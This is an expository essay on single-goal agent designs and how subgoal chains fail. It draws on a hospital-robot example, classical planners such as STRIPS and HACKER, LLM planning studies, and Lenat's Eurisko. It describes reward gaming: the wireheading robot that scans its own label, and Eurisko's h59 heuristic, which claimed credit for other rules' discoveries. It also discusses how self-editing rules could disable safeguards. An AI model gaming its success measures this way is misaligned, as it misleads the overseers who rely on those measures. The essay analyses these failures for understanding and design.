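# Goal systems that derive all behaviour from one top-level goal, and how they fail

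## How a chain of subgoals works and where it can break

A goal system is the part of an agent that represents what the agent wants and turns that into choices. In some designs for artificial agents, the goal system contains a single top-level goal, which the agent values for its own sake. Everything else the agent pursues is a subgoal, a state it wants only because it predicts that the state will bring about another goal. Planning programs in the 1970s had this structure, and language-model agents that split a long job into parts have a similar one in 2026.

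Deriving every other goal from one top-level goal is appealing because designers can set the system's purpose in one place, and a change there should alter all the goals below it. But each subgoal depends on a prediction that achieving it will serve the goal above it. That prediction can be wrong from the start, go out of date, or miss a side effect. The system can also stop relying on the prediction and keep pursuing the subgoal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for a benevolent machine, supplied much of the vocabulary for these failures and called the top-level goal a "supergoal".

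### A robot with one errand

Take a hospital robot whose top-level goal is that a patient on ward 6 receives a vial of insulin by eight in the morning. To hand over the vial, the robot has to be on the ward. The ward is on the third floor, so the robot has to ride the lift, and to get as far as the lift it needs a charged battery. From the bottom up, the plan reads:

charged battery → in the lift → on the ward → insulin delivered

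Each state is a subgoal of the state to its right, which is its parent goal. These terms are relative, so "on the ward" is the parent goal of "in the lift" and also a subgoal of the delivery. Each arrow is a predictive link, the belief that achieving the subgoal makes its parent goal more likely. Only the delivery has value in itself. The other states, such as a charged battery, inherit value from their parent goals, link by link back from the delivery, and this inherited value is called their desirability.

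Every subgoal in the chain should therefore lose its value if the delivery no longer matters. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example. Someone who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate. The drive, the car and the keys all stop being useful at once, so the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by phone. People make this adjustment without noticing, but a machine needs some process that passes the change down the chain to the last subgoal.

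### What an action is worth

The rule for scoring an action compares two futures:

worth of an action = V × [P(goal if done) − P(goal if not done)]

Here V is the value of the goal and P is a probability. Suppose the delivery is worth 100, and the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the insulin if it charges first and a 30% chance if it leaves without charging. Charging is then worth 100 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 60, minus any value lost by charging.

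The second probability is easy to forget. Suppose a porter delivers the insulin whenever the robot fails to turn up. The patient then has an 85% chance of getting it even if the robot never charges, and charging is now worth 5. The battery and the lift work as before, but the goal no longer depends much on them.

Subtracting the second term, the probability of success without the action, also keeps the agent from mistaking a sign for a cause. The corridor lights on ward 6 come on at half past seven, when the nurses arrive, and nearly every successful delivery follows soon afterwards. A robot that learned only this association might start switching on the lights to make deliveries succeed. But switching on the lights doesn't bring the nurses, so success is equally likely with or without the action, and the action scores zero. Yudkowsky requires that, throughout the goal system, an action inherit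 desirability only if the goal is more likely to be reached with the action than without it.

### Subgoals as stored shortcuts

An agent with unlimited computing power could choose actions without using subgoals. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a decision system with only four ingredients: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a value for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In its example, a sister has pneumonia. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, and her living has a value of 1. The system multiplies each probability by that value, compares 0.9 with 0.3, and gives the penicillin. It never assigns a value to the state "penicillin in the bloodstream", because the calculation includes only actions and final outcomes.

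A system still needs subgoals because searching through every complete plan can take too much computation. If a plan has 20 steps and each step offers 10 possible acts, there are 10^20 complete plans. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. If three intermediate states divide the plan into four legs of five steps each, the search covers 4 × 10^5 = 400,000 sequences, which the same computer could score in under a millisecond. Yudkowsky treats subgoals as cached (stored) states between decisions and the top-level goal, and holds that enough computing power could always eliminate them. His example is Deep Blue, a chess program that relied on brute force but still rated positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces have no value in chess except as a means of winning.

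People seem to save effort in a similar way. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people stick to goals once they have chosen them, and argue that this saves mental effort and protects the chosen goal from interference. This stubbornness can look irrational from outside, roughly as one would expect of a shortcut that usually works.

The saving depends on the assumption that it does not matter how the agent reaches the intermediate state, but often it does. For example, getting into the car is a step towards driving to the shop, but an agent could get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. The essay on terminal values uses this example to argue that a planner must sometimes disregard the stored value of a subgoal and work out the real consequences of the particular action.

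### When the links multiply, and when they do not

An event can inherit desirability from a later state in proportion to its chance of leading to that state. In Yudkowsky's example, a state has a desirability of 14.81 and an earlier event has an 83% chance of leading to it, all else being equal, so the event inherits 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the state's desirability drops to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35. For a longer chain, the natural approach is to keep multiplying by the probability of each link.

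Whether that is legitimate depends on a condition. Write C for an early step, B for the step between, and A for the goal. The true chance of reaching A by way of C has two parts:

P(A if C) = P(B if C) × P(A if B and C) + P(no B if C) × P(A if C but no B)

An agent that multiplies its stored links computes only P(B if C) × P(A if B). This equals P(A if C) if A never happens without B, and if A depends on C only through B. The second condition means that once the agent has reached B, how it got there doesn't affect the chance of A. Philosophers of probability then say that B "screens off" C from A.

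The first clause matters less, because working with differences takes care of it. As long as A depends on C only through whether B happens, the differences multiply exactly:

P(A if C) − P(A if not C) = [P(B if C) − P(B if not C)] × [P(A if B) − P(A if not B)]

Suppose charging raises the robot's chance of reaching the ward from 0.4 to 0.9, and being on the ward raises the chance of a delivery from 0.2 (because the porter might make it anyway) to 0.9. If a delivery is worth 100, multiplying that by the two increases makes charging worth 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. Using the success rates instead of the increases would give 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81.

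No such adjustment helps if the screening-off condition fails. Suppose the hospital also has a goods lift, and 90 of the robot's 100 trips in it end on ward 6. The robot's log records 1,000 arrivals on the ward by all routes, 900 of which ended in a delivery. Multiplying the 90% chance that C leads to B by the 90% chance that B leads to A gives the goods lift an 81% chance of a delivery. But the goods lift opens into a ward storeroom whose door the robot cannot open. All 90 arrivals by goods lift are therefore among the 100 that failed, and the true chance is 0%.

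Both stored links are accurate in this example, but joining them fails because P(A if B) is 0.9, while P(A if B and C) is 0. William Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* discusses a case of the same form, in which the last state has a probability of 1/2 given the middle state, but 0 given both the first and middle states. Playing cards fit those numbers, since every heart is red and half the red cards are diamonds, but no heart is a diamond.

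The same paper sets out a theorem, credited to Tomoji Shogenji, that if C raises the probability of B, B raises the probability of A, and B screens off C from A, then C raises the probability of A. Without the screening-off condition, this result is not guaranteed. Even with it, the support an early item gives to a later one shrinks as the chain gets longer, as Shogenji and Roche (2014) prove in *Dwindling Confirmation*. This fits the product of differences, since each factor is normally below 1.

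The mistake is easy to detect if the robot counts goods-lift trips against deliveries, because three failures in a row would happen less than once in a hundred times if the chance of success really were 81%. Correcting it is harder. Lowering the estimate for the link from the goods lift to the ward would make a true belief false. Lowering the estimate for the link from the ward to the delivery would also affect the main lift, which accounts for the other 910 arrivals and all 900 deliveries, a success rate of 99%. After another 100 trips in the goods lift, the log would show 900 deliveries from 1,090 arrivals, or 83%, and the robot would be underrating a good route.

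The description of the middle state needs to change. "On the ward" covers two situations, one with a clear way to the patient and one behind a closed door, and the plan works once the robot represents them separately. Yudkowsky similarly argues that A, B and C are descriptions, that descriptions define categories, and that categories have exceptions. He adds that a good reasoner would not draw the long link from C to A, or would soon correct it. That is plausible where failures are frequent and do little harm, but less reassuring for a step that the agent takes only once.

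### Long chains, retries and detours

Even a chain of sound links can fail. If the links fail independently and each works with probability p, a chain of n links works with probability p^n. A robot whose errand has 20 links, each 95% reliable, completes it with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so it fails nearly two times in three.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps at which a chain's chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the chance of success at each step. The chain's chance of success falls below one half at 14 steps if each step is 95% reliable, and at 69 steps if each is 99% reliable, so a small gain per step allows a much longer chain. They assume that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the system never corrects itself. Measured agents depart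 from constant rates in both directions. Sinha and colleagues found that language models made more errors once their own earlier errors were in view. Ord (2025) fitted a constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, but later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls as a task proceeds.

Retries affect a chain's chance of success more than anything else. If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. All 20 steps then succeed with probability 0.9975^20, or about 0.95, which is the same as the chance of completing a single step without retries.

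That figure holds only if the robot notices every failure. If it notices half of them, each step succeeds with probability 0.974 and the chain with probability 0.59. Language models in particular have trouble noticing their failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that a model correcting its own reasoning without an outside check does not reliably get more accurate and can get worse.

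Retries also help only when a step fails by chance, not when it fails because of a false belief. A robot stopped by the closed storeroom door will be stopped again on the tenth trip. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzle-like tasks, found the same pattern in language models. When a model was consistently wrong on a single step, the chain could not succeed, and taking a majority vote over repeated attempts did not help.

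An alternative route can help where a retry cannot, because it may avoid the bad link. It helps more if the agent can switch routes partway through a plan. Two complete and independent 20-link plans, each with a 36% chance of working, give a 59% chance that at least one works. With an independent alternative at every link, the chance is about 95%, the same as with perfect retries. The routes also have to be separate, because if both lifts depend on the same charged battery, the errand can never be more reliable than the battery.

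### Six ways for a chain to break

The goods lift is an example of a wrong link, a prediction that was false when the agent made it. A subgoal is stale when it rests on a prediction that was once true but no longer is. For example, the patient goes home at seven, but the robot's plan does not change, so it still brings the patient's insulin to the ward at eight.

A subgoal conflict occurs when achieving one subgoal blocks another subgoal of the same parent goal. To ride the lift, the robot needs to charge its battery and arrive before half past seven, when the morning traffic begins. Each subgoal is sensible on its own, but charging takes until a quarter to eight, so a robot that finishes charging will arrive too late.

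In a subgoal stomp, an action taken for a subgoal damages the goal that the subgoal was meant to serve. For example, the robot goes down the corridor at full speed to reach the ward on time, and the vial breaks. Whether the robot foresees this depends on its predictive horizon, meaning how far ahead and how widely it checks the consequences of an action. If it checks only whether it will reach the ward by eight, it will find nothing wrong with the speed. A wider check would predict the breakage but take more of the computing time that subgoals are meant to save, so a system that uses subgoals remains somewhat exposed to stomps.

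Writers use "subgoal stomp" in two senses. Yudkowsky applies it to a subgoal that interferes with a higher goal, and his mildest example is putting on your shoes before your socks. LessWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* defines it as the replacement of the higher goal by the subgoal, and equates it with "goal displacement". From here on, "subgoal stomp" means only the first and "goal displacement" means the second, because they call for different remedies. A subgoal stomp leaves the goal system intact, and a better prediction would have prevented the damage. In goal displacement, the agent comes to pursue the subgoal for its own sake, like the man in LessWrong's example who sets out to get rich so he can live better and becomes a workaholic who cares only about the money.

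Goal displacement can look just like a stale subgoal to an observer, who can tell them apart by giving the agent the missing information. A robot with a stale subgoal turns back once it learns that the patient has gone home, while a robot that has come to value a full battery for its own sake will stay on the charging dock whatever it learns about patients.

Wireheading happens when a system, or a part of it, raises the measure of its success instead of achieving the goal being measured. For example, a hospital may count a robot's delivery as complete when someone scans the label on the vial, and the robot may scan the label itself in the corridor. A robot that is trying to deliver the vial, and treats the scan as evidence of delivery, will not cheat this way if it predicts accurately, because it will predict that a false scan doesn't deliver the vial. But if the robot is trying to increase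 the number of scans, accurate prediction makes it better at cheating.

| Break | What happens | The hospital robot | Would better prediction prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | The subgoal does not lead to its parent goal, or not by this route | Takes the goods lift and gets stuck in the storeroom | Yes |
| Stale subgoal | The agent pursues a subgoal after its parent goal, or the link to it, has lapsed | Brings insulin for a patient who has gone home | Yes, if the news reaches the subgoal |
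| Subgoal conflict | Achieving one subgoal undoes or blocks another subgoal of the same parent | Charges until the lift is no longer free | Yes, if the agent checks the subgoals together |
| Subgoal stomp | An action for a subgoal damages the goal that the subgoal was meant to serve | Hurries to the ward and breaks the vial | Yes, if the predictive horizon is wide enough |
| Goal displacement | The agent comes to pursue a subgoal for its own sake | Stays on the dock with a full battery | No |
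| Wireheading | The system, or a part of it, raises the measure of success instead of achieving what is measured | Scans the label in the corridor | No, if its choices aim at the measure |

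## Planning programs of the 1970s: subgoals that undo each other

A planning program has to build its own plan, whereas the hospital robot was given one. The oldest method is means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used in their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program compares the current state with the goal and picks an operator (an action it has a description of) that would remove a difference between them. It then checks the operator's preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can be taken. Any precondition that does not hold becomes a new subgoal, and the program applies the same method to it.

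Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote the planner STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute for a wheeled robot called Shakey. STRIPS ran on a similar loop and described each operator by its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) traces the loop for a robot in room 1 that has to fetch a box from room 2. No box is in room 1, so STRIPS picks "push the box through the door", which would put one there. The robot must be in room 2 to push the box, so getting there becomes the subgoal. "Go through the door" achieves this subgoal, and its preconditions already hold, so the plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

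A predictive link in STRIPS is therefore just an entry in a list, and the program treats it as certain.

### Three blocks and two subgoals

Subgoals can undo each other when a goal has two parts. In a planning problem called the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

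If the program begins with "A on B", it moves C, which is in the way, to the table and puts A on B. To get B onto C, it then has to take A off B, which undoes the subgoal it has just achieved. Beginning with "B on C" is worse. The program can put B on C straight away, but this leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three, and freeing A means taking B off C.

| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Interleaved |
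|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes move 1) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes move 2) | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table (undoes move 4) | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

The three-move plan starts on "A on B" by clearing A, interrupts that subgoal to put B on C, and then returns to put A on B. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, showed that STRIPS would find the five-move plan but could not find a shorter one, because it finished one subgoal before starting the next.

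This subgoal conflict is mild, because the finished tower satisfies both subgoals and they interfere with each other only during construction. The program also has all the information it needs. Its description of "put A on B" correctly records that B will no longer be clear, but the loop never compares that entry with what the other subgoal will require.

Sussman used the term "linear assumption" for the habit of solving subgoals one after another. In *Planning and Problem Solving*, a chapter in an artificial intelligence handbook, Cohen (1982) defends this habit as a sensible shortcut. Ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a program with no information about the right order may do better to pick one and repair it than to try them all.

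Repair is easy in the blocks world because the program can reverse every move, but elsewhere it may be impossible. Tate gives the example of swapping the values of two registers in a computer. If register X holds 1 and register Y holds 2, copying Y into X achieves half of the swap but destroys the only copy of the 1. Copying X into Y first destroys the 2 instead. The program has to save one value in a third register before it works on either subgoal.

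### Conflicts as bugs

In *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), Sussman treated planning as a kind of programming. His system HACKER kept a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none of them fitted the problem. His earlier *Progress Report* on the project (1973) distinguishes several kinds of bug by their symptoms.

The simplest bug is an unsatisfied prerequisite. HACKER tries to move A, finds C on top of it, and adds code that clears A before the move. Conflicts between subgoals are caught differently. Whenever HACKER achieves a subgoal, it protects the result until the whole job is done, and an attempt to disturb a protected fact raises an error called a "protection violation". HACKER then traces back through the reasons for the offending move. If every move was forced, and the protection exists only because one subgoal happened to come first, it swaps the two subgoals.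 A block that moves twice in a row points to a different bug, because the first move should have put the block in its final place. HACKER lets such a plan finish and corrects the first move afterwards. Sussman had not yet coded this debugging knowledge when he wrote his report, so this account describes a design.

HACKER could also learn from a conflict between subgoals. After each repair, it wrote a "critic", a rule that checked later plans for the same conflict, even if the blocks had different names (Levitin, 1985, *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors*). HACKER had to make each kind of error once before it had a critic for it.

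Reversing the order of the subgoals solves the tower problem when all three blocks start on the table. It fails on the Sussman anomaly, where either order undoes a protected subgoal. Tate reports that HACKER would then allow the violation and end up with the same five moves as STRIPS.

Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, gave each achieved goal a "holding period", the stretch of the plan during which it has to stay true. On the anomaly, INTERPLAN first tries "A on B" and then "B on C", but clearing B undoes "A on B" during its holding period. It reverses the two, but clearing A then undoes "B on C" during its holding period. INTERPLAN then takes the precondition that caused the second clash, "A is clear", and moves it in front of "B on C". HACKER could only move a whole subgoal, not part of one. The change gives INTERPLAN the three-move plan after about two seconds of computing.

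### Causal links and threats

Partial-order planners avoid most of this trial and error by leaving the order of steps open for as long as they can. Cohen describes how NOAH, an early example from the mid-1970s, imposed an order only where the preconditions of its steps required one. Later partial-order planners also record causal links. Each link consists of a step, a condition that the step makes true, and a later step that relies on that condition. Another step threatens the link if it makes the condition false and could fall between the two linked steps. The planner then places the threatening step before or after both linked steps, and if neither is possible, it has to change the plan.

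The anomaly needs three steps:

| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C to the table | C clear | A clear | C on A |
| Move B onto C | B clear, C clear | B on C | C clear |
| Move A onto B | A clear, B clear | A on B | B clear |

"Move B onto C" relies on B being clear at the start. "Move A onto B" would cover B, and no step can come before the start, so "move A onto B" has to come after "move B onto C". Similarly, "move C to the table" relies on C being clear at the start. "Move B onto C" would cover C, so it has to come after "move C to the table". Only the three-move plan satisfies both requirements, and the planner can find it without first building a tower in the wrong order.

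A causal link is a predictive link that also covers a period of time. It records both the belief that clearing A helps to put A on B and the requirement that A stay clear between those two steps. Checking for threats takes little computation, since a plan with 20 steps and 40 links needs at most 800 comparisons, but choosing the steps can still take a long search.

The comparisons protect only conditions that a step or the goal requires. If the designers of the hospital robot had described a delivery as "vial on ward 6" and left out "vial intact", no causal link would cover breakage, and a planner would find no threat in a step that makes the robot race down the corridor. So causal links deal well with subgoal conflicts, but they prevent a subgoal stomp only when the goal description includes the condition that would be damaged.

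### When a safe order exists

Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) gave a test for when the linear assumption is safe. A set of subgoals is serializable if, in some order, the agent can always achieve the next one without undoing any it has already achieved. In the anomaly, achieving "B on C" and then "A on B" works if C is already on the table, but not if B is put on C while C is still on A. This order therefore doesn't always work, and the two subgoals are not serializable.

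If we add a third subgoal, "C on the table", the program can achieve it first, then put B on C without moving C, and then put A on B without moving either. Building from the bottom up is a safe order for any tower. This is similar to the repair for the goods lift, which better described the state in the middle of the plan.

Some problems have no convenient set of serializable subgoals. Anyone who solves a Rubik's Cube one piece at a time has to disturb finished pieces to place the remaining ones. Korf's earlier work on the cube handled this with stored sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces and then restore them. A rule that no achieved subgoal may ever be undone would forbid such sequences, so a planner needs to distinguish undoing a subgoal temporarily from undoing it permanently.

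### Shakey's triangle tables

Causal links let a planner detect conflicts between planned steps, but a plan can also fail because the world differs from the planner's model. Fikes and colleagues considered having Shakey make a new plan after every action, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. Instead, a separate program, PLANEX, supervised the plan using a triangle table. The table's entries are effectively causal links, recording the facts that each step supplies to each later step.

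PLANEX uses the table to find a "kernel" for each step, which is the set of facts that must be true for the plan to reach the goal from that step onwards. Before every action, it tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal already holds, it stops. Otherwise it carries out the latest step whose kernel is true, which lets it skip steps that are no longer needed and repeat steps that failed. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

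Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, works through an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The plan has six steps:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Push it next to box 2.
3. Go to room 2.
4. Go to box 3.
5. Push box 3 into room 1.
6. Push it next to box 2.

The robot's model is wrong in three ways. Box 1 is already next to box 2, an unknown box is in the way, and the door to room 2 is closed. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the model and tries again. It arrives where the model places box 1, finds nothing, takes a picture and corrects the location. PLANEX can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the push and sends the robot to the door. When the robot finds the door closed, no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room. Once box 3 is in room 1, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the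 last push.

The same test can shorten a bad plan. Fikes and colleagues note that STRIPS sometimes produced a step followed by another that reversed it, and that PLANEX would skip both. In the five-move tower plan, A goes onto B and then back to the table. After the first move all three blocks are clear, so the kernel for "B onto C" is already true, and PLANEX would skip to that step and finish in three moves in total. It couldn't fix a register swap this way, because the first copy would already have overwritten one of the two values.

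Triangle tables therefore work as a remedy for some stale subgoals. But PLANEX checks the robot's model rather than the world, so in Fikes's example it sends the robot to box 1 to prepare for a push that was unnecessary from the start. It also doesn't check whether the task is still wanted. If the people who wanted the boxes together changed their minds, every kernel would still lead towards pushing them together.

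### How hard planning is

Tom Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be rewritten as a STRIPS problem, so a fast method for all STRIPS problems would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

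Planning is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. For example, an agent might have 30 switches, all off, that it can change only in the order of a binary counter. The problem can be described with 30 actions, one for each switch, but turning every switch on takes 2^30 − 1 steps, more than a billion.

Checking a given chain is much easier. The program goes through the steps in order, confirms that each step's preconditions hold, and updates the facts. For 20 steps with three preconditions each, that is 60 look-ups. Bylander's result therefore gives no reason to doubt that an agent can check a chain it already has, provided the chain is of reasonable length. But it does mean that no known method can always quickly find a chain, or show that none exists, which is what an agent needs after an old chain has broken. This limits Yudkowsky's claim that a clean goal system needs almost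 no extra computing. Checking by look-up also assumes that every action has one known outcome, whereas a robot in a real corridor has to predict outcomes as well.

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and many planning problems are far easier. In the blocks world, finding the shortest plan is hard, but a program can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

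### Language models on the same problems

Until recently, language models were poor planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine of them with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, and found that even the best did not plan robustly. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found better results with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks, and accepted a plan only if a separate program confirmed that it worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solved 245 tasks. The best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task, but the planner ran on a single processor, and the language model needed far more computing.

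The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised the blocks world from the structure of the rules alone, so some of its success there may come from seeing similar problems in training. It solved all 45 tasks in a domain with repetitive sequences of actions, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where an older conventional planner solved 34.

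Corrêa and colleagues also found that the model often moved every block to the table and built the goal from scratch, instead of mixing unstacking with stacking or keeping the parts of a tower that were already right. On the Sussman anomaly this method happens to give the three-move plan, since only C has to come down. On larger problems it avoids subgoal conflicts but takes extra moves.

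## Eurisko: a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

STRIPS and INTERPLAN used action descriptions written by people. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and developed at Stanford University, could also rewrite its own rules and add new ones. To judge which rules were worth keeping, it passed credit back from good results to the rules that had contributed to them. One rule earned a nearly top rating by adding its name to discoveries other rules had made.

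Eurisko had a standing instruction to find new concepts, conjectures and rules that its own tests rated highly, in fields from number theory to designing fleets for a war game. This was the closest it came to having a single top-level goal like the hospital robot's.

### Tasks, rules and Worth

Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program with three nested loops. Eurisko chose a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics (rules of thumb) that might help with the task. Each task had a priority and a list of reasons for doing it.

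*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), a log from March 1981, shows how Eurisko's agenda worked. Eurisko began looking for examples of perfect squares, a task with priority 825. It had no examples of squaring a number, so it set the task aside and added another, with priority 824, to produce some. After squaring 200 numbers, it returned to the first task and recorded 200 perfect squares. The second task was in effect a subgoal of the first. Each task also carried a credit tag naming the heuristic that had proposed it, H7 for the perfect squares and H10 for the squaring.

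The reasons for a task could become outdated while it waited. Lenat noticed that a waiting task's priority often fell but almost never rose, so Eurisko needed to re-examine only the task at the top of the agenda. If that task's priority had dropped below the next task's, Eurisko moved it down and re-examined the new top task.

Eurisko stored both concepts and heuristics as "units", which were records with named slots. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) describes a heuristic as a bundle of attributes that includes its conditions, actions, origin and worth. A heuristic could therefore edit another heuristic just as it could edit a concept from number theory.

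The Worth slot held a number between 0 and 1,000. In the war game, for example, the energy gun started with a Worth of 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to stop the gun. Ships armed with it kept losing, and its Worth fell to 100. A heuristic's Worth depended on how useful its results had been.

Other things being equal, Eurisko ran the heuristic with the higher Worth first. In the code in the 1981 log, a heuristic called H1 sets the priority of a new task to the average of H1's Worth and that of the concept involved. Another heuristic deleted units that kept leading to useless results, once their Worth had dropped to 175 or below. So a heuristic with an inflated Worth would survive longer and have more influence on what the program did next.

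### How h59 reached 999

Lenat reports that h59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues examined it but could not see what made it so valuable. They then monitored it and found that h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture.

Under the scoring rule for actions, h59 gets no credit for adding its name to another rule's discovery. If a conjecture is worth 900 and Eurisko would have found it with or without h59, then h59's contribution is 900 × (1 − 1) = 0. But Eurisko never compared the two cases. It credited any heuristic named in the record, which worked only as long as heuristics did not write their own names there.

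This is wireheading by an intermediate part of the system. Eurisko used a heuristic's Worth as a proxy for its contribution, and h59 raised its own Worth without contributing. Doing so required no understanding of the credit system, because Eurisko repeatedly changed its heuristics and kept those that scored well, and one of those changes happened to produce h59.

The change may have been small. In the 1981 log, credit tags are ordinary pieces of code inside the slots that Eurisko edited. One edit produced a new version of H1 whose tasks would carry a tag for H1-2, an older variant. Another produced a version with a Worth of 291 instead of 705. Lenat had split heuristics into many short slots, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, because small edits to short pieces more often produced a working heuristic. This probably also made h59 easier to produce by chance, since the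 line that assigned credit was as easy to change as any other.

The program still found the same conjectures and gave them the same ratings, but it could no longer rely on Worth to choose among its heuristics. Yudkowsky later argued that a more capable system would treat such a short-circuit as a fault. No part of Eurisko compared Worth with the contribution it was supposed to measure, so Lenat had to do that himself.

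Eurisko found similar loopholes in the war game, but there they counted as successes, because the game's score was the goal itself and Worth was only a stand-in for one. In the Traveller tournament, each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules said that a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. Its fleets won in 1981 and, under changed rules, again in 1982. Lenat admits that such designs have little to do with real naval warfare, but answers that the aim was to win the tournament.

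### The protected layer

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could change any safeguard added to it, such as a rule that removed names added to a discovery after it was made. An edit that disabled this rule would raise the Worth of any heuristic whose name the rule had been removing, and the process that had kept h59 would tend to keep that edit too.

Lenat's remedy was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He describes it in only one sentence, but the fault implies some of what it had to do. It had to protect the list of discoverers as well as the code that adds up credit, because if h59 could still write to that list, correct arithmetic would still have given it 999. Something other than the heuristic also had to record which heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared.

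A program cannot improve a layer of its code that is protected from its own changes. This was a small loss for Eurisko, since Lenat reports that its attempts to rewrite its own control code had always produced bugs.

The layer would not have stopped another strange heuristic, which classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for Eurisko to eliminate them. Eurisko had made this heuristic itself and eliminated it among the first, which ended the problem. Lenat calls this lucky. If Eurisko had worked through 100 machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted about 50 others before reaching this one. The fault was a wrong link, the false assumption that deleting all these heuristics would improve the program. Deleting bad heuristics was part of Eurisko's normal work, so code that protected the credit record would not have blocked it.

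### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about h59 comes from Lenat. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a slightly different account, in which the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in the slots that recorded their creator. The effect is the same, but Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his article does not independently confirm the story.

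Eurisko's public tournament victories were partly Lenat's work. He reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. Some of the Worth values in those runs therefore partly reflected his judgement. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and the program with 40%.

Critics had already questioned AM, Eurisko's predecessor, which started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of research based on impressive programs whose techniques remain obscure, which makes the work hard for others to build on. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, still held that nobody had established exactly why AM succeeded or why it eventually stopped making discoveries.

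Lenat came to think that AM had benefited from a coincidence. It worked by altering short programs in the language Lisp, and such programs often happen to define useful mathematical ideas. Heuristics do not fit Lisp so closely, and Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that getting a program to discover new heuristics was much harder than they had expected. Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and produced 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

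These doubts are about how much the programs discovered, and they give less reason to question the story of h59. A heuristic like h59 can arise whenever heuristics can write to the credit record and the system keeps those with high scores, and both were true of Eurisko.

For decades outsiders could not check this, because Lenat kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding it in November 2023 in an archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected Lenat's directories until his death. seveno4's port, published as *EURISKO*, runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used, and White_Flame reports that the code needed almost no changes. So a working program existed, and the 1981 log from the same archive confirms the agenda, the credit tags and the editable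 Worth slots. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports a run that reproduced h59 or a winning fleet.

### Rules that pay each other

Even an accurate list of participants doesn't show how much each one contributed. Another approach is to make each part of a system pay for what it uses.

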